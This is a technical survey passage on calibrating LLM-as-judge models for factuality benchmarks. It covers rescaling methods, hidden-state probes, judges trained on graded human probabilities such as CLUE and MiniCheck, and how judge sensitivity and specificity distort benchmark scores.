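Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of support. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as finding the non-decreasing step function $f$ that minimises $\sum_i(f(p_i)-v_i)^2$. The usual algorithm sorts the claims by confidence and treats each as a block with a value of 1 or 0. Whenever a block's value is higher than the next block's, the algorithm merges the two and uses the average value of their claims.

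The ten claims above, ordered from lowest to highest confidence, have the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The algorithm merges the claims at 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 into a block with a value of 0.67. The four claims with lower confidence get 0, and the three with higher confidence get 1. These values of 0 and 1 come from only three or four claims each, so they would probably be too extreme for new claims.

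*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found this kind of overfitting when adjusting scores that combined several judges' votes. These scores took few distinct values, and isotonic regression memorised the calibration data. Temperature scaling couldn't correct errors that were larger on one side, and Platt scaling was the most reliable default.

The right method also depends on the number of labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable benefit from linear rescaling with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. Morandi found that with 100 labelled items, a linear correction gave a better distribution of ratings than a flexible method that reshapes the whole distribution. With 1,500 items, the flexible method did better on every measure.

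### Why rescaling can't improve the ranking

If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(p_i)>g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i>p_j$. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so it can't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever $a$ is positive. Applying a threshold $t$ to the adjusted confidence gives the same verdicts as applying $g^{-1}(t)$ to the original. Rescaling can therefore make the scores meaningful as probabilities, but any verdicts it produces could also be obtained by changing the threshold on the original scores.

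Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties. In the example, the unsupported claim at 0.93 now ties with two supported claims it used to outrank, which raises AUROC from 92 to 96 even though the new scores do not distinguish the three claims.

If a judge is near chance, as the first MiRAGE video judge was, its scores contain almost no information for Platt scaling to use. The best $a$ is close to zero, so every claim gets roughly the same confidence, which is the share of supported claims in the calibration set.

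The same limit applies to real judges. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, 14 of 17 adjustments brought judges' ratings significantly closer to human ones, but the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, although some of the methods could have reordered items.

Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee the right benchmark score either. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used isotonic regression to match judges' average ratings to workers' ratings almost perfectly. But when it applied a threshold to the adjusted ratings, the share counted as acceptable was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant that didn't depend on the judge's output did about as well.

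### Estimating a label preference without labels

Contextual calibration needs no labelled claims beyond any examples already in the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on "Positive". The method divides each label's probability by the probability it got on the empty input and picks the label with the larger result:

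$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid \text{N/A})}.$$

With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. It subtracts $\log(0.618/0.382)=0.48$ from the log-odds of every input, so AUROC stays the same. In the terms used here, the method is a way to improve human alignment. Zhao and colleagues call it "calibration", but point out that they don't mean matching confidence to accuracy.

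The gains varied greatly by task. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9% when it was given no examples. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, its accuracy didn't change without examples and rose only from 58.7% to 60.4% with four.

Entailment tests, which resemble judgements of support, expose a flaw in the method. If both the evidence and the claim are "N/A", they match, and a model may reasonably decide that one supports the other. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled inputs instead:

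$$\hat p(y)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_i),\qquad \hat y_i=\arg\max_y\ \frac{p(y\mid x_i)}{\hat p(y)}.$$

About ten inputs were enough for good results. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on three entailment tests, with one example in the prompt.

| Test | Small, unadjusted | Small, contextual | Small, batch | Large, unadjusted | Large, contextual | Large, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
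| MNLI | 68.5% | 60.1% | 75.1% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| RTE | 80.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 85.4% |

Batch calibration can cause a factuality benchmark to rank systems in the wrong order. With two labels, it sets the threshold at the judge's average confidence, which works best when about half the claims are supported. Suppose a judge gives 0.98 to half of the supported claims, 0.80 to the other half, and 0.20 to every unsupported claim. For a system with 50% of its claims supported, the average is about 0.55 and the benchmark correctly reports 50%. For a system with 90% supported, the average is 0.82, so every claim at 0.80 fails and the benchmark reports 45%, which ranks the better system below the worse one.

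Using a single average over claims from all the systems would avoid that reversal, though the threshold would still depend on the overall mix. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the correction by a factor chosen on labelled data, which raised average accuracy over 13 tasks by about one point.

Both methods need token probabilities, and they do little for judges that reason before they answer. For example, a correction of 0.48 in log-odds lowers a verdict token's probability only from 0.999 to 0.998.

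### Mapping verdicts to human labels

Some judges return only labels or ratings. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, learned a linear mapping from these to human labels. Each row of a matrix $Z$ has a 1 in the column for the judge's label and 0 elsewhere, and $Y$ records the human labels in the same way. The mapping is

$$\hat W=(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top Y,$$

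where $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because each row contains a single 1, the entry for judge label $k$ and human label $j$ is almost exactly the share of items with judge label $k$ that people labelled $j$. The method then picks the largest entry, so it amounts to a lookup table that replaces each of the judge's labels with the human label that most often accompanies it.

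A judge with two labels gains little from this mapping. The mapping leaves the judge's "supported" verdicts unchanged unless people disagree with most of them, and then it changes them all to "unsupported". On LLMBar Natural, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the mapping changed nothing.

The study tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 tasks, usually with 100 items for learning the mapping and 300 for testing it. It reports an average improvement in agreement of 142%. That figure averages the relative gain on each task, so tasks where the judge's agreement began near zero dominate it. Claude's agreement rose from 5.6% to 79.9% for classifying a chatbot's replies to medical questions, a relative gain of about 1,320%, and from 4.5% to 79.7% for judging the fluency of summaries, a relative gain of about 1,670%. Without those two tasks, Claude's average relative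 gain falls from 117% to 14%. Its median gain over all 29 tasks was about 5 percentage points.

Five tasks come closest to judging support. One is SummEval's consistency rating. The others ask whether a piece of machine-written reasoning contains a contradiction.

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval consistency | 83.6% → 85.4% | 68.8% → 84.4% | 68.8% → 77.8% |
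| Contradiction, CosmosQA | 68.6% → 78.0% | 57.2% → 77.9% | 61.6% → 78.0% |
| Contradiction, DROP | 88.2% → 93.4% | 71.2% → 94.0% | 86.5% → 94.5% |
| Contradiction, e-SNLI | 93.3% → 95.3% | 50.6% → 96.6% | 93.5% → 94.2% |
| Contradiction, GSM8K | 80.7% → 83.6% | 55.3% → 83.3% | 80.5% → 83.8% |

On the contradiction tasks, three judges of very different quality end up with almost the same score, most likely because the mapping gives nearly every item the most common human label. It may do the same on SummEval, where experts nearly always gave the top rating. Agreement can therefore rise while the verdicts become less informative. When the mapping was learned from only 20 items, Claude's agreement on SummEval consistency fell slightly, to 82.5%.

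### Probes on hidden states

A probe can change the order of claims because it uses information that the judge's stated confidence may not contain. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, took the vector of internal activations $h$ from a middle layer of the judge at the last token, and trained a linear function of it to predict whether the verdict was right:

$$\hat y=w\cdot h+b .$$

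The judge was left unchanged, and $w$ and $b$ were chosen to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 judgements, half from questions with known answers and half from human preferences.

In each test, the judge chose the better of two answers. The comparison methods were stated confidence and two versions of sampled confidence, each with ten runs per judgement. The table gives expected calibration errors for two of the judges, and its figures for sampled confidence are from the version based on the majority verdict.

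| Judge and test | Accuracy | Stated | Sampled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.030 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, MMLU-Pro | 85% | 0.048 | 0.199 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

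The study lists factuality among its tasks, but the closest test is MMLU-Pro, which has questions about academic subjects. The judge had no source to check, so the results don't show how well a probe would judge whether evidence supports a claim.

The probes were better at calibrating probabilities than at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, their AUROC for the latter ranged from 52 to 71 across seven judges. For Llama 70B it was 58.1, compared with 58.0 for stated confidence.

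The probes did worse than the simpler methods only on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates on easy material. The probes were also trained on harder judgements, where the judges were wrong more often, so they predicted too many errors on RewardBench.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) is closer to judging support, since it tests whether a probe can detect from a model's hidden states that an answer departs from its source. The probe's AUROC averaged 86 across three kinds of task in RAGTruth. But all the training and test labels followed the same annotation rules, so the probe may have partly learned those rules.

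Using a probe requires labelled verdicts for training and access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

### Visual judges

An early result with images suggested that a single temperature might work for almost any dataset or prompt. In *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of each class. They learned a temperature on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and used it on other datasets and prompts. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.063 to 0.022. Learning a separate temperature from labels for each new task reduced it to 0.009.

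The best temperature was nearly the same across datasets and prompts, but each version of CLIP needed its own. CLIP was choosing from a fixed list of classes, which is much simpler than deciding whether a video supports a sentence.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) dealt with a similar difference between models without using labels to set the threshold. It checks each object that a vision-language model mentions in a caption by asking the same model, "Is there a *X* in this image?" The probability of "yes" separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 90 to 95, far above that of the near-chance video judge. But the models' probability scales differed so much that refusing 35% of mentions required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

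CLOSE therefore uses ranks instead of probabilities. It compares each mention with a memory of earlier ones and calculates a risk

$$r=0.7\,R(1-p)+0.3\,R(s),$$

where $R$ is the rank in that memory divided by its size, $p$ is the probability of "yes", and $s$ is the score of a probe on the model's hidden states. The probe learns from automatic signals, such as how much the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the photograph. CLOSE refuses a mention if its risk is in the top share $q$ of the memory, and then has the model rewrite that part of the caption.

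Using ranks solves the problem of scale. The probe improves discrimination slightly, raising AUROC by 1 to 2 points over the question alone. The method needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images to start, although Wang and Lai used labelled images to choose which layers of the model to read. With $q$ at 20%, the number of invented objects in LLaVA's captions for 500 photographs fell from 431 to 183, and the captions lost 50 of their 1,232 real objects.

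Ranks still depend on small differences between extreme probabilities. When software stored Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities in single precision, 55% of mentions on one dataset tied at exactly 1, and a target refusal rate of 50% resulted in an actual rate of 91%. Double precision brought the actual rate to 49.5%.

CLOSE controls how many mentions it refuses but not how many of its decisions are wrong. With $q$ at 35%, it removed 23% of the real objects mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 14% of those mentioned by Qwen3.5-9B, which had invented more objects. The method is therefore useful for cleaning up captions but unsuitable for scoring models. A benchmark that used the same $q$ for every model, with a separate memory for each, would report about the same share of supported claims for all of them.

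### What breaks an adjustment

A change in the share of supported claims breaks probability calibration even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose the share was $\pi$ in the calibration set and is $\pi'$ in the new data, while the judge's confidences on supported claims and on unsupported claims keep the same distributions. Bayes' rule gives the corrected confidence:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

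If half the claims in the calibration set are supported, a calibrated confidence of 0.80 should become 0.97 on a new set where 90% are supported, and 0.50 where only 20% are. This adjustment requires knowing $\pi'$, the share of new claims that are supported, which is what a factuality benchmark is meant to measure. Sensitivity and specificity don't change under these assumptions, so a threshold chosen to maximize balanced accuracy still does so, but one chosen for accuracy or F1 may no longer be the best.

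*HalluScan* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen for F1 can transfer badly. In its tests, 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. *Grounding Probes* reports a similar drop at a fixed threshold of 0.5, from an F1 of 0.76 overall to 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time. Both drops are partly due to the metric, because F1 falls when errors are rare.

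A new domain can also change how the judge responds to supported and unsupported claims, and then the formula above no longer applies. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, was far more lenient on one set of dialogue summaries than on claims written by ChatGPT. Sometimes an adjustment keeps most of its benefit on new data. When van den Burg and colleagues learned a mapping for the coherence of reasoning on one dataset and applied it to another, Mixtral's agreement rose from 35% to 66%, compared with 77% for a mapping learned on the second dataset itself. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detectors, concludes that detectors trained with more labels often do better on familiar data but transfer less well. It recommends that researchers publish the calibration procedure along with the score.

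A new version of the judge can make an adjustment invalid even if the claims and prompt stay the same. The two versions may use different parts of the confidence scale, as LLaVA and Qwen do, and a probe may no longer fit because training has changed the hidden states. A benchmark that updates its judge should run the new version on the old calibration set and refit the adjustment. The human labels can be reused, so only the new model's verdicts are needed.

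## Training judges to give graded probabilities

Unlike rescaling, training can add information that a judge's confidence lacked, because it changes how the judge processes the evidence as well as the number it outputs. But most training sets have only two labels, so they don't distinguish borderline claims from obvious ones. Some researchers have therefore collected probabilities from people and trained models to reproduce them. They usually call a model "calibrated" if its probabilities are close to the human ones, but this is a graded form of human alignment and doesn't guarantee probability calibration.

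### Human probabilities for written claims

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced these labels with a probability. Crowd workers saw five sentence pairs at a time and used a slider to rate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. The scale was finer near 0% and 100%, where people are most sensitive to small differences. The researchers averaged two or three ratings for each of 61,597 pairs from SNLI, an existing inference dataset.

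The ratings distinguished cases that SNLI had given the same label. SNLI labeled all four hypotheses below "neutral" for the premise that a man is singing into a microphone.

| Hypothesis | Human probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A man is performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

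These ratings measure how likely a hypothesis is to be true, not whether the premise supports it. People gave 84% to the hypothesis that the man is on a stage, although the premise doesn't mention a stage and so doesn't establish that he is on one. A judge that learned from these ratings and used a threshold of 0.5 would accept many claims that are likely but unsupported.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to give a probability $\hat y$ for each pair, using the loss

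$$-y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y),$$

where $y$ is the human probability. Over many similar pairs, this loss is lowest when $\hat y$ equals the average of their labels. On the development set, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings, compared with 0.70 for a fresh round of human ratings. A version that saw only the hypothesis reached 0.38, so the wording of a hypothesis gave away part of its rating.

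Training on a small number of graded labels worked better than training on a much larger number of category labels. The model's correlation on test pairs was 0.63 after training on about 55,000 graded pairs, but only 0.50 after training on roughly 500,000 pairs labeled with their category's average probability (0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction). In the second case, the model's predictions clustered around those three values.

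### A token for each level of confidence

Models that write their confidence in digits tend to reuse a few numbers. To avoid this, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gave each bin its own token. The final score is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to these tokens in a single step, so it can fall anywhere on the scale.

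Human probabilities are scarce, so Wang and colleagues added two other sources of training data. Four open models wrote out their reasoning and estimated probabilities for two more inference datasets. When the estimates differed widely, another model rated the reasoning behind each one, and better-rated estimates got more weight. The other source was pairs of statements for which only the order was known, such as a more and a less plausible ending to a story. If $\hat y_1$ is the probability for the more plausible statement and $\hat y_2$ for the other, the loss is

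$$\max\{0,\ \delta-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)\},$$

which is zero once the two differ by the margin $\delta$ in the right direction.

A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with Chen and colleagues' ratings. GPT-4o and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using prompts alone, reached at most 0.70. The fresh human ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The model-written labels made no difference on this test but raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.79 on EntailmentBank, a dataset that requires more complex reasoning. Training on ordered pairs raised accuracy at choosing story endings from 75.5% to 95.7%, though the training included examples from the same dataset. On COPA, a causal reasoning test left out of training, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 89.3%.

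Nearly all these results depend on order, so they are evidence of better discrimination, not of probability calibration.

### Human probabilities for video claims

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, extended the task to sound and video. They chose ten topics, including the Notre-Dame fire and the 2025 Canadian election, from WikiVideo, a dataset whose claims already had yes/no labels. Four expert annotators watched the videos, estimated the probability that each claim was true, and recorded whether the picture, the sound or both had informed each estimate. The resulting test set has 2,526 video–claim pairs. In a pilot where all four annotators rated the same claims, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71.

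The instructions made these probabilities closer to judgements of support than Chen and colleagues' ratings were. Annotators could use general knowledge, but they had to give 0% to any claim the video contradicted or had nothing to do with. If a news video about the Harrow Street library does not cover lending, the claim that the library lends books gets 0%, even though it is almost certainly true. Annotators were told to choose a lower number when in doubt.

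Zhang and colleagues trained a single model on both kinds of rating, so it has to learn two meanings for the same number. A rating near 0 means that a written hypothesis is probably false, but for a claim about a video it may mean only that the video contains no evidence for the claim.

### How CLUE learns a probability

CLUE is the graded judge that appeared in MiRAGE's 2026 revision. It starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model that takes text, sound and video. The researchers had no human probabilities for the training videos, so they used a larger model as a teacher. The teacher judged each claim five times, with new reasoning each time, and the average became the training label. CLUE learns to predict that average in a single pass.

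In the pilot, averaging five judgements raised the accuracy of one candidate teacher, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B, from 0.657 in a single run to 0.857. The published accuracies are all consistent with a sample of 105 claims, which would make the gain 21 claims. A majority vote over the five judgements did just as well. Averaging added only three percentage points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, so the single Qwen3-VL run may have scored low by chance.

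The published squared error of Qwen3-VL's averaged judgements, 0.0000156, is harder to believe. It would put the teacher's judgements within about half a percentage point of the typical human rating, even though one in seven of its verdicts was wrong. The figure may come from comparing averages over many claims instead of individual ratings.

CLUE has 100 confidence tokens, each covering a hundredth of the scale. For a claim with label $y$, the training target $Q$ is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on $y$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the label is 0.70, the token at 0.70 gets about 8% of the target probability, a token 0.10 away gets about 1%, and one 0.20 away gets almost nothing. A target with all its probability on one token would penalise a guess of 0.71 as much as a guess of 0.05.

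Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and CLUE's own distribution $P$ over the tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This is zero when the two match, and it becomes large when CLUE gives little probability to tokens that have a lot in the target. The final probability is the weighted sum

$$\hat p=\sum_i f(b_i)\,p_i,$$

where $f(b_i)$ is the value that token $i$ stands for.

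Suppose the teacher's five judgements of a claim are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The label is their average, 0.70. After training, CLUE might put a probability of 0.2 on the token for 0.65, 0.5 on the token for 0.75 and 0.3 on the token for 0.85. Its answer is

$$0.2\times0.65+0.5\times0.75+0.3\times0.85=0.76.$$

The sum discards some information. A model that splits its probability equally between 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.50, as does a model that puts all its probability on 0.50. Labels at the ends of the scale cause a smaller problem, because half of a curve centred on 0 falls below 0. A model that matched its target exactly would give about 0.02 or 0.04 instead of 0, depending on how the software handles that half.

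### Smaller errors but fewer correct verdicts

The table compares two versions of CLUE with two larger models that were only prompted. One version of CLUE uses the confidence tokens, and the other writes its probability as ordinary text. Error is the mean squared distance from the human probability, times 100.

| Judge | Text, error | Video, error | Sound, error | Video with sound, error | Video, accuracy | Sound, accuracy | Video with sound, accuracy |
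|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7.5 | 10.5 | – | – | 81.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 11.4 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 50.5% | 66.6% | 45.2% |
| CLUE, written number | 8.1 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 56.3% | 71.5% | 54.3% |
| CLUE, confidence tokens | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 74.6% | 70.2% | 70.1% |

With confidence tokens, CLUE had a lower error on video than Qwen3-VL, a model ten times its size, but Qwen3-VL gave more correct yes/no verdicts. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that CLUE outperformed every other method on yes/no judgements in every modality.

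The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, while squared error depends on how far it is from the human rating. Suppose people rated 100 claims as either 0 or 1. Judge A always answers 0.95 or 0.05 and is right on 81 claims. Judge B gives those same probabilities on 50 claims and is right on all of them, but answers 0.55 or 0.45 on the other 50 and is right on half. Judge A has higher accuracy, 81% against 75%, but its total squared error is 17 against Judge B's 13, because all of Judge A's mistakes are confident.

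The method of comparison may also have contributed. Qwen3-VL gave verdicts and probabilities in response to separate prompts, so it could answer "yes" to a claim and still give it a low probability. CLUE's verdicts came from applying a threshold of 0.5 to its probabilities, and a better threshold might have raised its accuracy. Without AUROC figures, there is no way to tell which model ranked the claims better.

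The yes/no labels may not match the graded ones either. On sound, the version of CLUE that wrote its number had an error of 3.4, but 28.5% of its verdicts were wrong. If every human rating were 0 or 1 and agreed with the yes/no label, each wrong verdict would have a squared error of at least 0.25, and the average over all verdicts would be at least 0.071, or 7.1 on the scale used for the 3.4. So either many ratings lie between 0 and 1, or the two sets of labels disagree.

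CLUE also had an advantage unrelated to how well it processes video and audio, because it had trained on other WikiVideo topics. It could learn from them how this dataset's annotations use the scale, while the larger models had only a description of the scale in their prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that temperature scaling barely changed the larger models' squared error. A fairer test would fit Platt scaling to the larger models' outputs on the topics CLUE trained on.

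Low squared error did not always mean low calibration error. On Chen and colleagues' written pairs, Qwen3-VL had the lowest expected calibration error in the study, 0.03, even though CLUE had a lower squared error. Wang and colleagues' text model had a calibration error of 0.15. It may have been at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had reversed the stretching of Chen's slider scale before training, so the model predicted slider positions rather than probabilities unless someone converted its output back.

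### The balance of training examples

The full WikiVideo training data has 6.5 negative examples for every positive one. Zhang and colleagues tried several ratios and measured the results on video with sound. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1, which determine them only within a range.

| Positive to negative | Error | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
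|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.5 | 13.6 | 79.4% | 90–100% | 22–32% |
| 1 : 1 | 7.9 | 70.1% | 79–87% | 22–32% |
| 1 : 2 | 9.3 | 64.2% | 64–71% | 46–65% |
| 1 : 3 | 8.2 | 46.9% | 40–45% | 53–75% |
| 1 : 6.5 | 10.3 | 43.8% | 31–34% | 70–100% |

More negative examples made CLUE stricter, as the earlier formula for a change in the share of supported claims would predict. Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples from 1:1 to 1:6.5 divides the odds of support by 6.5, which would turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.26.

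The same calculation implies that between 73% and 81% of the test claims counted as supported. A judge that accepted every claim would therefore have been at least 73% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the version that Zhang and colleagues chose. That version's balanced accuracy was only about 55%. It rejected more supported claims than the 1:0.5 version did, and no more unsupported ones, although its probabilities were much closer to the human ratings.

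Zhang and colleagues chose the 1:1 ratio because it balanced squared error and accuracy, apparently using results on the test claims. Anyone building a benchmark that needs verdicts would do better to choose the ratio on labelled topics set aside for that purpose, and to compare balanced accuracy as well as squared error.

### Small judges trained on yes/no labels

A model can learn to give graded probabilities without graded labels. Even if every label is 0 or 1, Chen and colleagues' loss is lowest when the model's answer equals the share of similar claims that are supported. In practice, though, a model can learn its training labels so thoroughly that nearly all its answers are close to 0 or 1.

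*MiniCheck* (2024) describes three small judges trained with this kind of loss. Real errors are expensive to label, so the researchers had GPT-4 create synthetic ones. For the claim that the Harrow Street library was shut for more than two years, GPT-4 would write one sentence with the closing date and another with the reopening date, then a passage containing both. A second passage would leave out one of the dates. Only the first passage supports the claim, so a model can't learn the label from the claim's wording alone. MiRAGE's fine-tuned video judge may have been able to learn labels that way.

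Another method started from real documents, removed one sentence at a time and used GPT-4 to check which facts still had support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the best MiniCheck model also trained on 21,000 difficult inference examples. This 770-million-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

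MiniCheck uses a threshold of 0.5. The researchers note that most such judges give scores near the extremes, so a slightly different threshold would change few verdicts. They measured balanced accuracy but not calibration error, so the good results don't show that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

Seo and colleagues found that a later, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model did poorly on claims that combine facts from several documents. They built training data to address this weakness by having Llama 3.1 405B take a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer the question from another article. Repeating this produced a chain of facts, which Llama used to write a claim. To make unsupported versions, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail in the claim.

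They trained ClearCheck by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 ordinary inference examples. It learned to answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. On ClearFacts, their audited set of claims, ClearCheck's macro F1 was 83.8, compared with 81.1 for the same model trained without the new examples. Most of that gain came from claims about tables and claims that combine several documents. ClearCheck scored 2.6 points higher than MiniCheck but 4.9 points lower than o1 with examples in its prompt.

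Training on written reasoning seems to have been essential. When ClearCheck trained only on direct answers, it scored 80.9, no better than the model without the new examples. After training on both direct answers and written reasoning, it scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. It could therefore skip the reasoning without losing accuracy, and avoid the extreme token probabilities that often follow a written rationale. Seo and colleagues didn't test whether the probabilities of its direct answers were well calibrated.

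*ThinknCheck* (2026) reports an even larger effect of reasoning in a one-billion-parameter judge. The judge's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1% when it was trained on written reasoning and 57.5% when it was trained on answers alone. The answer-only version scored 21.7% on SciFact, far below chance, so it may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the evidence.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

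Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to state graded probabilities using only right-or-wrong feedback. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which subtracts a squared-error penalty for the stated confidence $q$. If the model's answer has a chance $a$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$a-\bigl[a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2\bigr].$$

The average reward is highest when $q=a$. A model with an 80% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.64 if it states 80%, but only 0.60 if it states 100%. At $q=a$ the average reward is $a^2$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

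When the correct labels are already known, reinforcement learning is unnecessary. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out that training directly on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less random variation. They build on what are often called decision models, which appeared in 2026 and answer a fixed kind of question with probabilities rather than text. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the method.

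Decision models are well calibrated on some tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.019 for Jev 1.14 when it chose the better of two answers. However, that is a preference task, which differs from judging whether evidence supports a claim. A decision model's answers can also depend heavily on wording. Antunes and colleagues cite a comparison in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between the descriptions of the two options changed about half of Jev's answers.

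Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6's accuracy, at 0.36% of the price, when it could read the verdict directly from the text. It fell behind when the verdict required reasoning, as in mathematics and logic. Many support judgements only require reading the text, but checking how long the library was closed is closer to a reasoning task. Jev's confidence helped to separate the two kinds of judgement. Li and colleagues accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to a reasoning judge. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

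Yes/no labels can work for images too. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes/no questions about whether generated images matched their reference material. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 96.2%, and the Brier score fell from 0.133 to 0.036. Most of that fall could come from accuracy alone, since a judge that was always certain and was right 96.2% of the time would score about 0.038. Adding the Brier score to the training loss did not improve results further.

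As of November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, with average balanced accuracies between 78.5% and 79.5%. The best evidence on how well they judge support comes from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company that sells fact-checking software, ran two commercial decision models on all 29,320 of the benchmark's test claims. When both models gave a claim high confidence, which happened for 20% of claims, the human label was "supported" 98.7% of the time.

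With a threshold of 0.5, though, each of the two models accepted about 89% of the supported claims and rejected only about 67% of the unsupported ones. A well-calibrated judge can be this lenient. If most claims in a collection are supported, it should give a doubtful claim a probability above 0.5, so the claim is accepted.

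## What judge errors do to benchmark scores

When a lenient judge accepts unsupported claims, they count toward the benchmark score. The two commercial decision models in *GauntletScore* accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, a system with 50% of its claims supported would score about 61%, and one with 80% supported would score about 78%, so a true lead of 30 points would appear as about 17. Score correction, one sense of "calibration", is meant to recover the true percentages from such scores.

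### From true score to raw score

Let $\theta$ be a system's true score, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, and $p$ its raw score, the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts supported claims at a rate equal to its sensitivity, $\text{Se}$, and unsupported claims at a rate of one minus its specificity, $\text{Sp}$. The expected raw score is therefore

$$E[p]=\theta\,\text{Se}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})=(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,\theta+(1-\text{Sp}).$$

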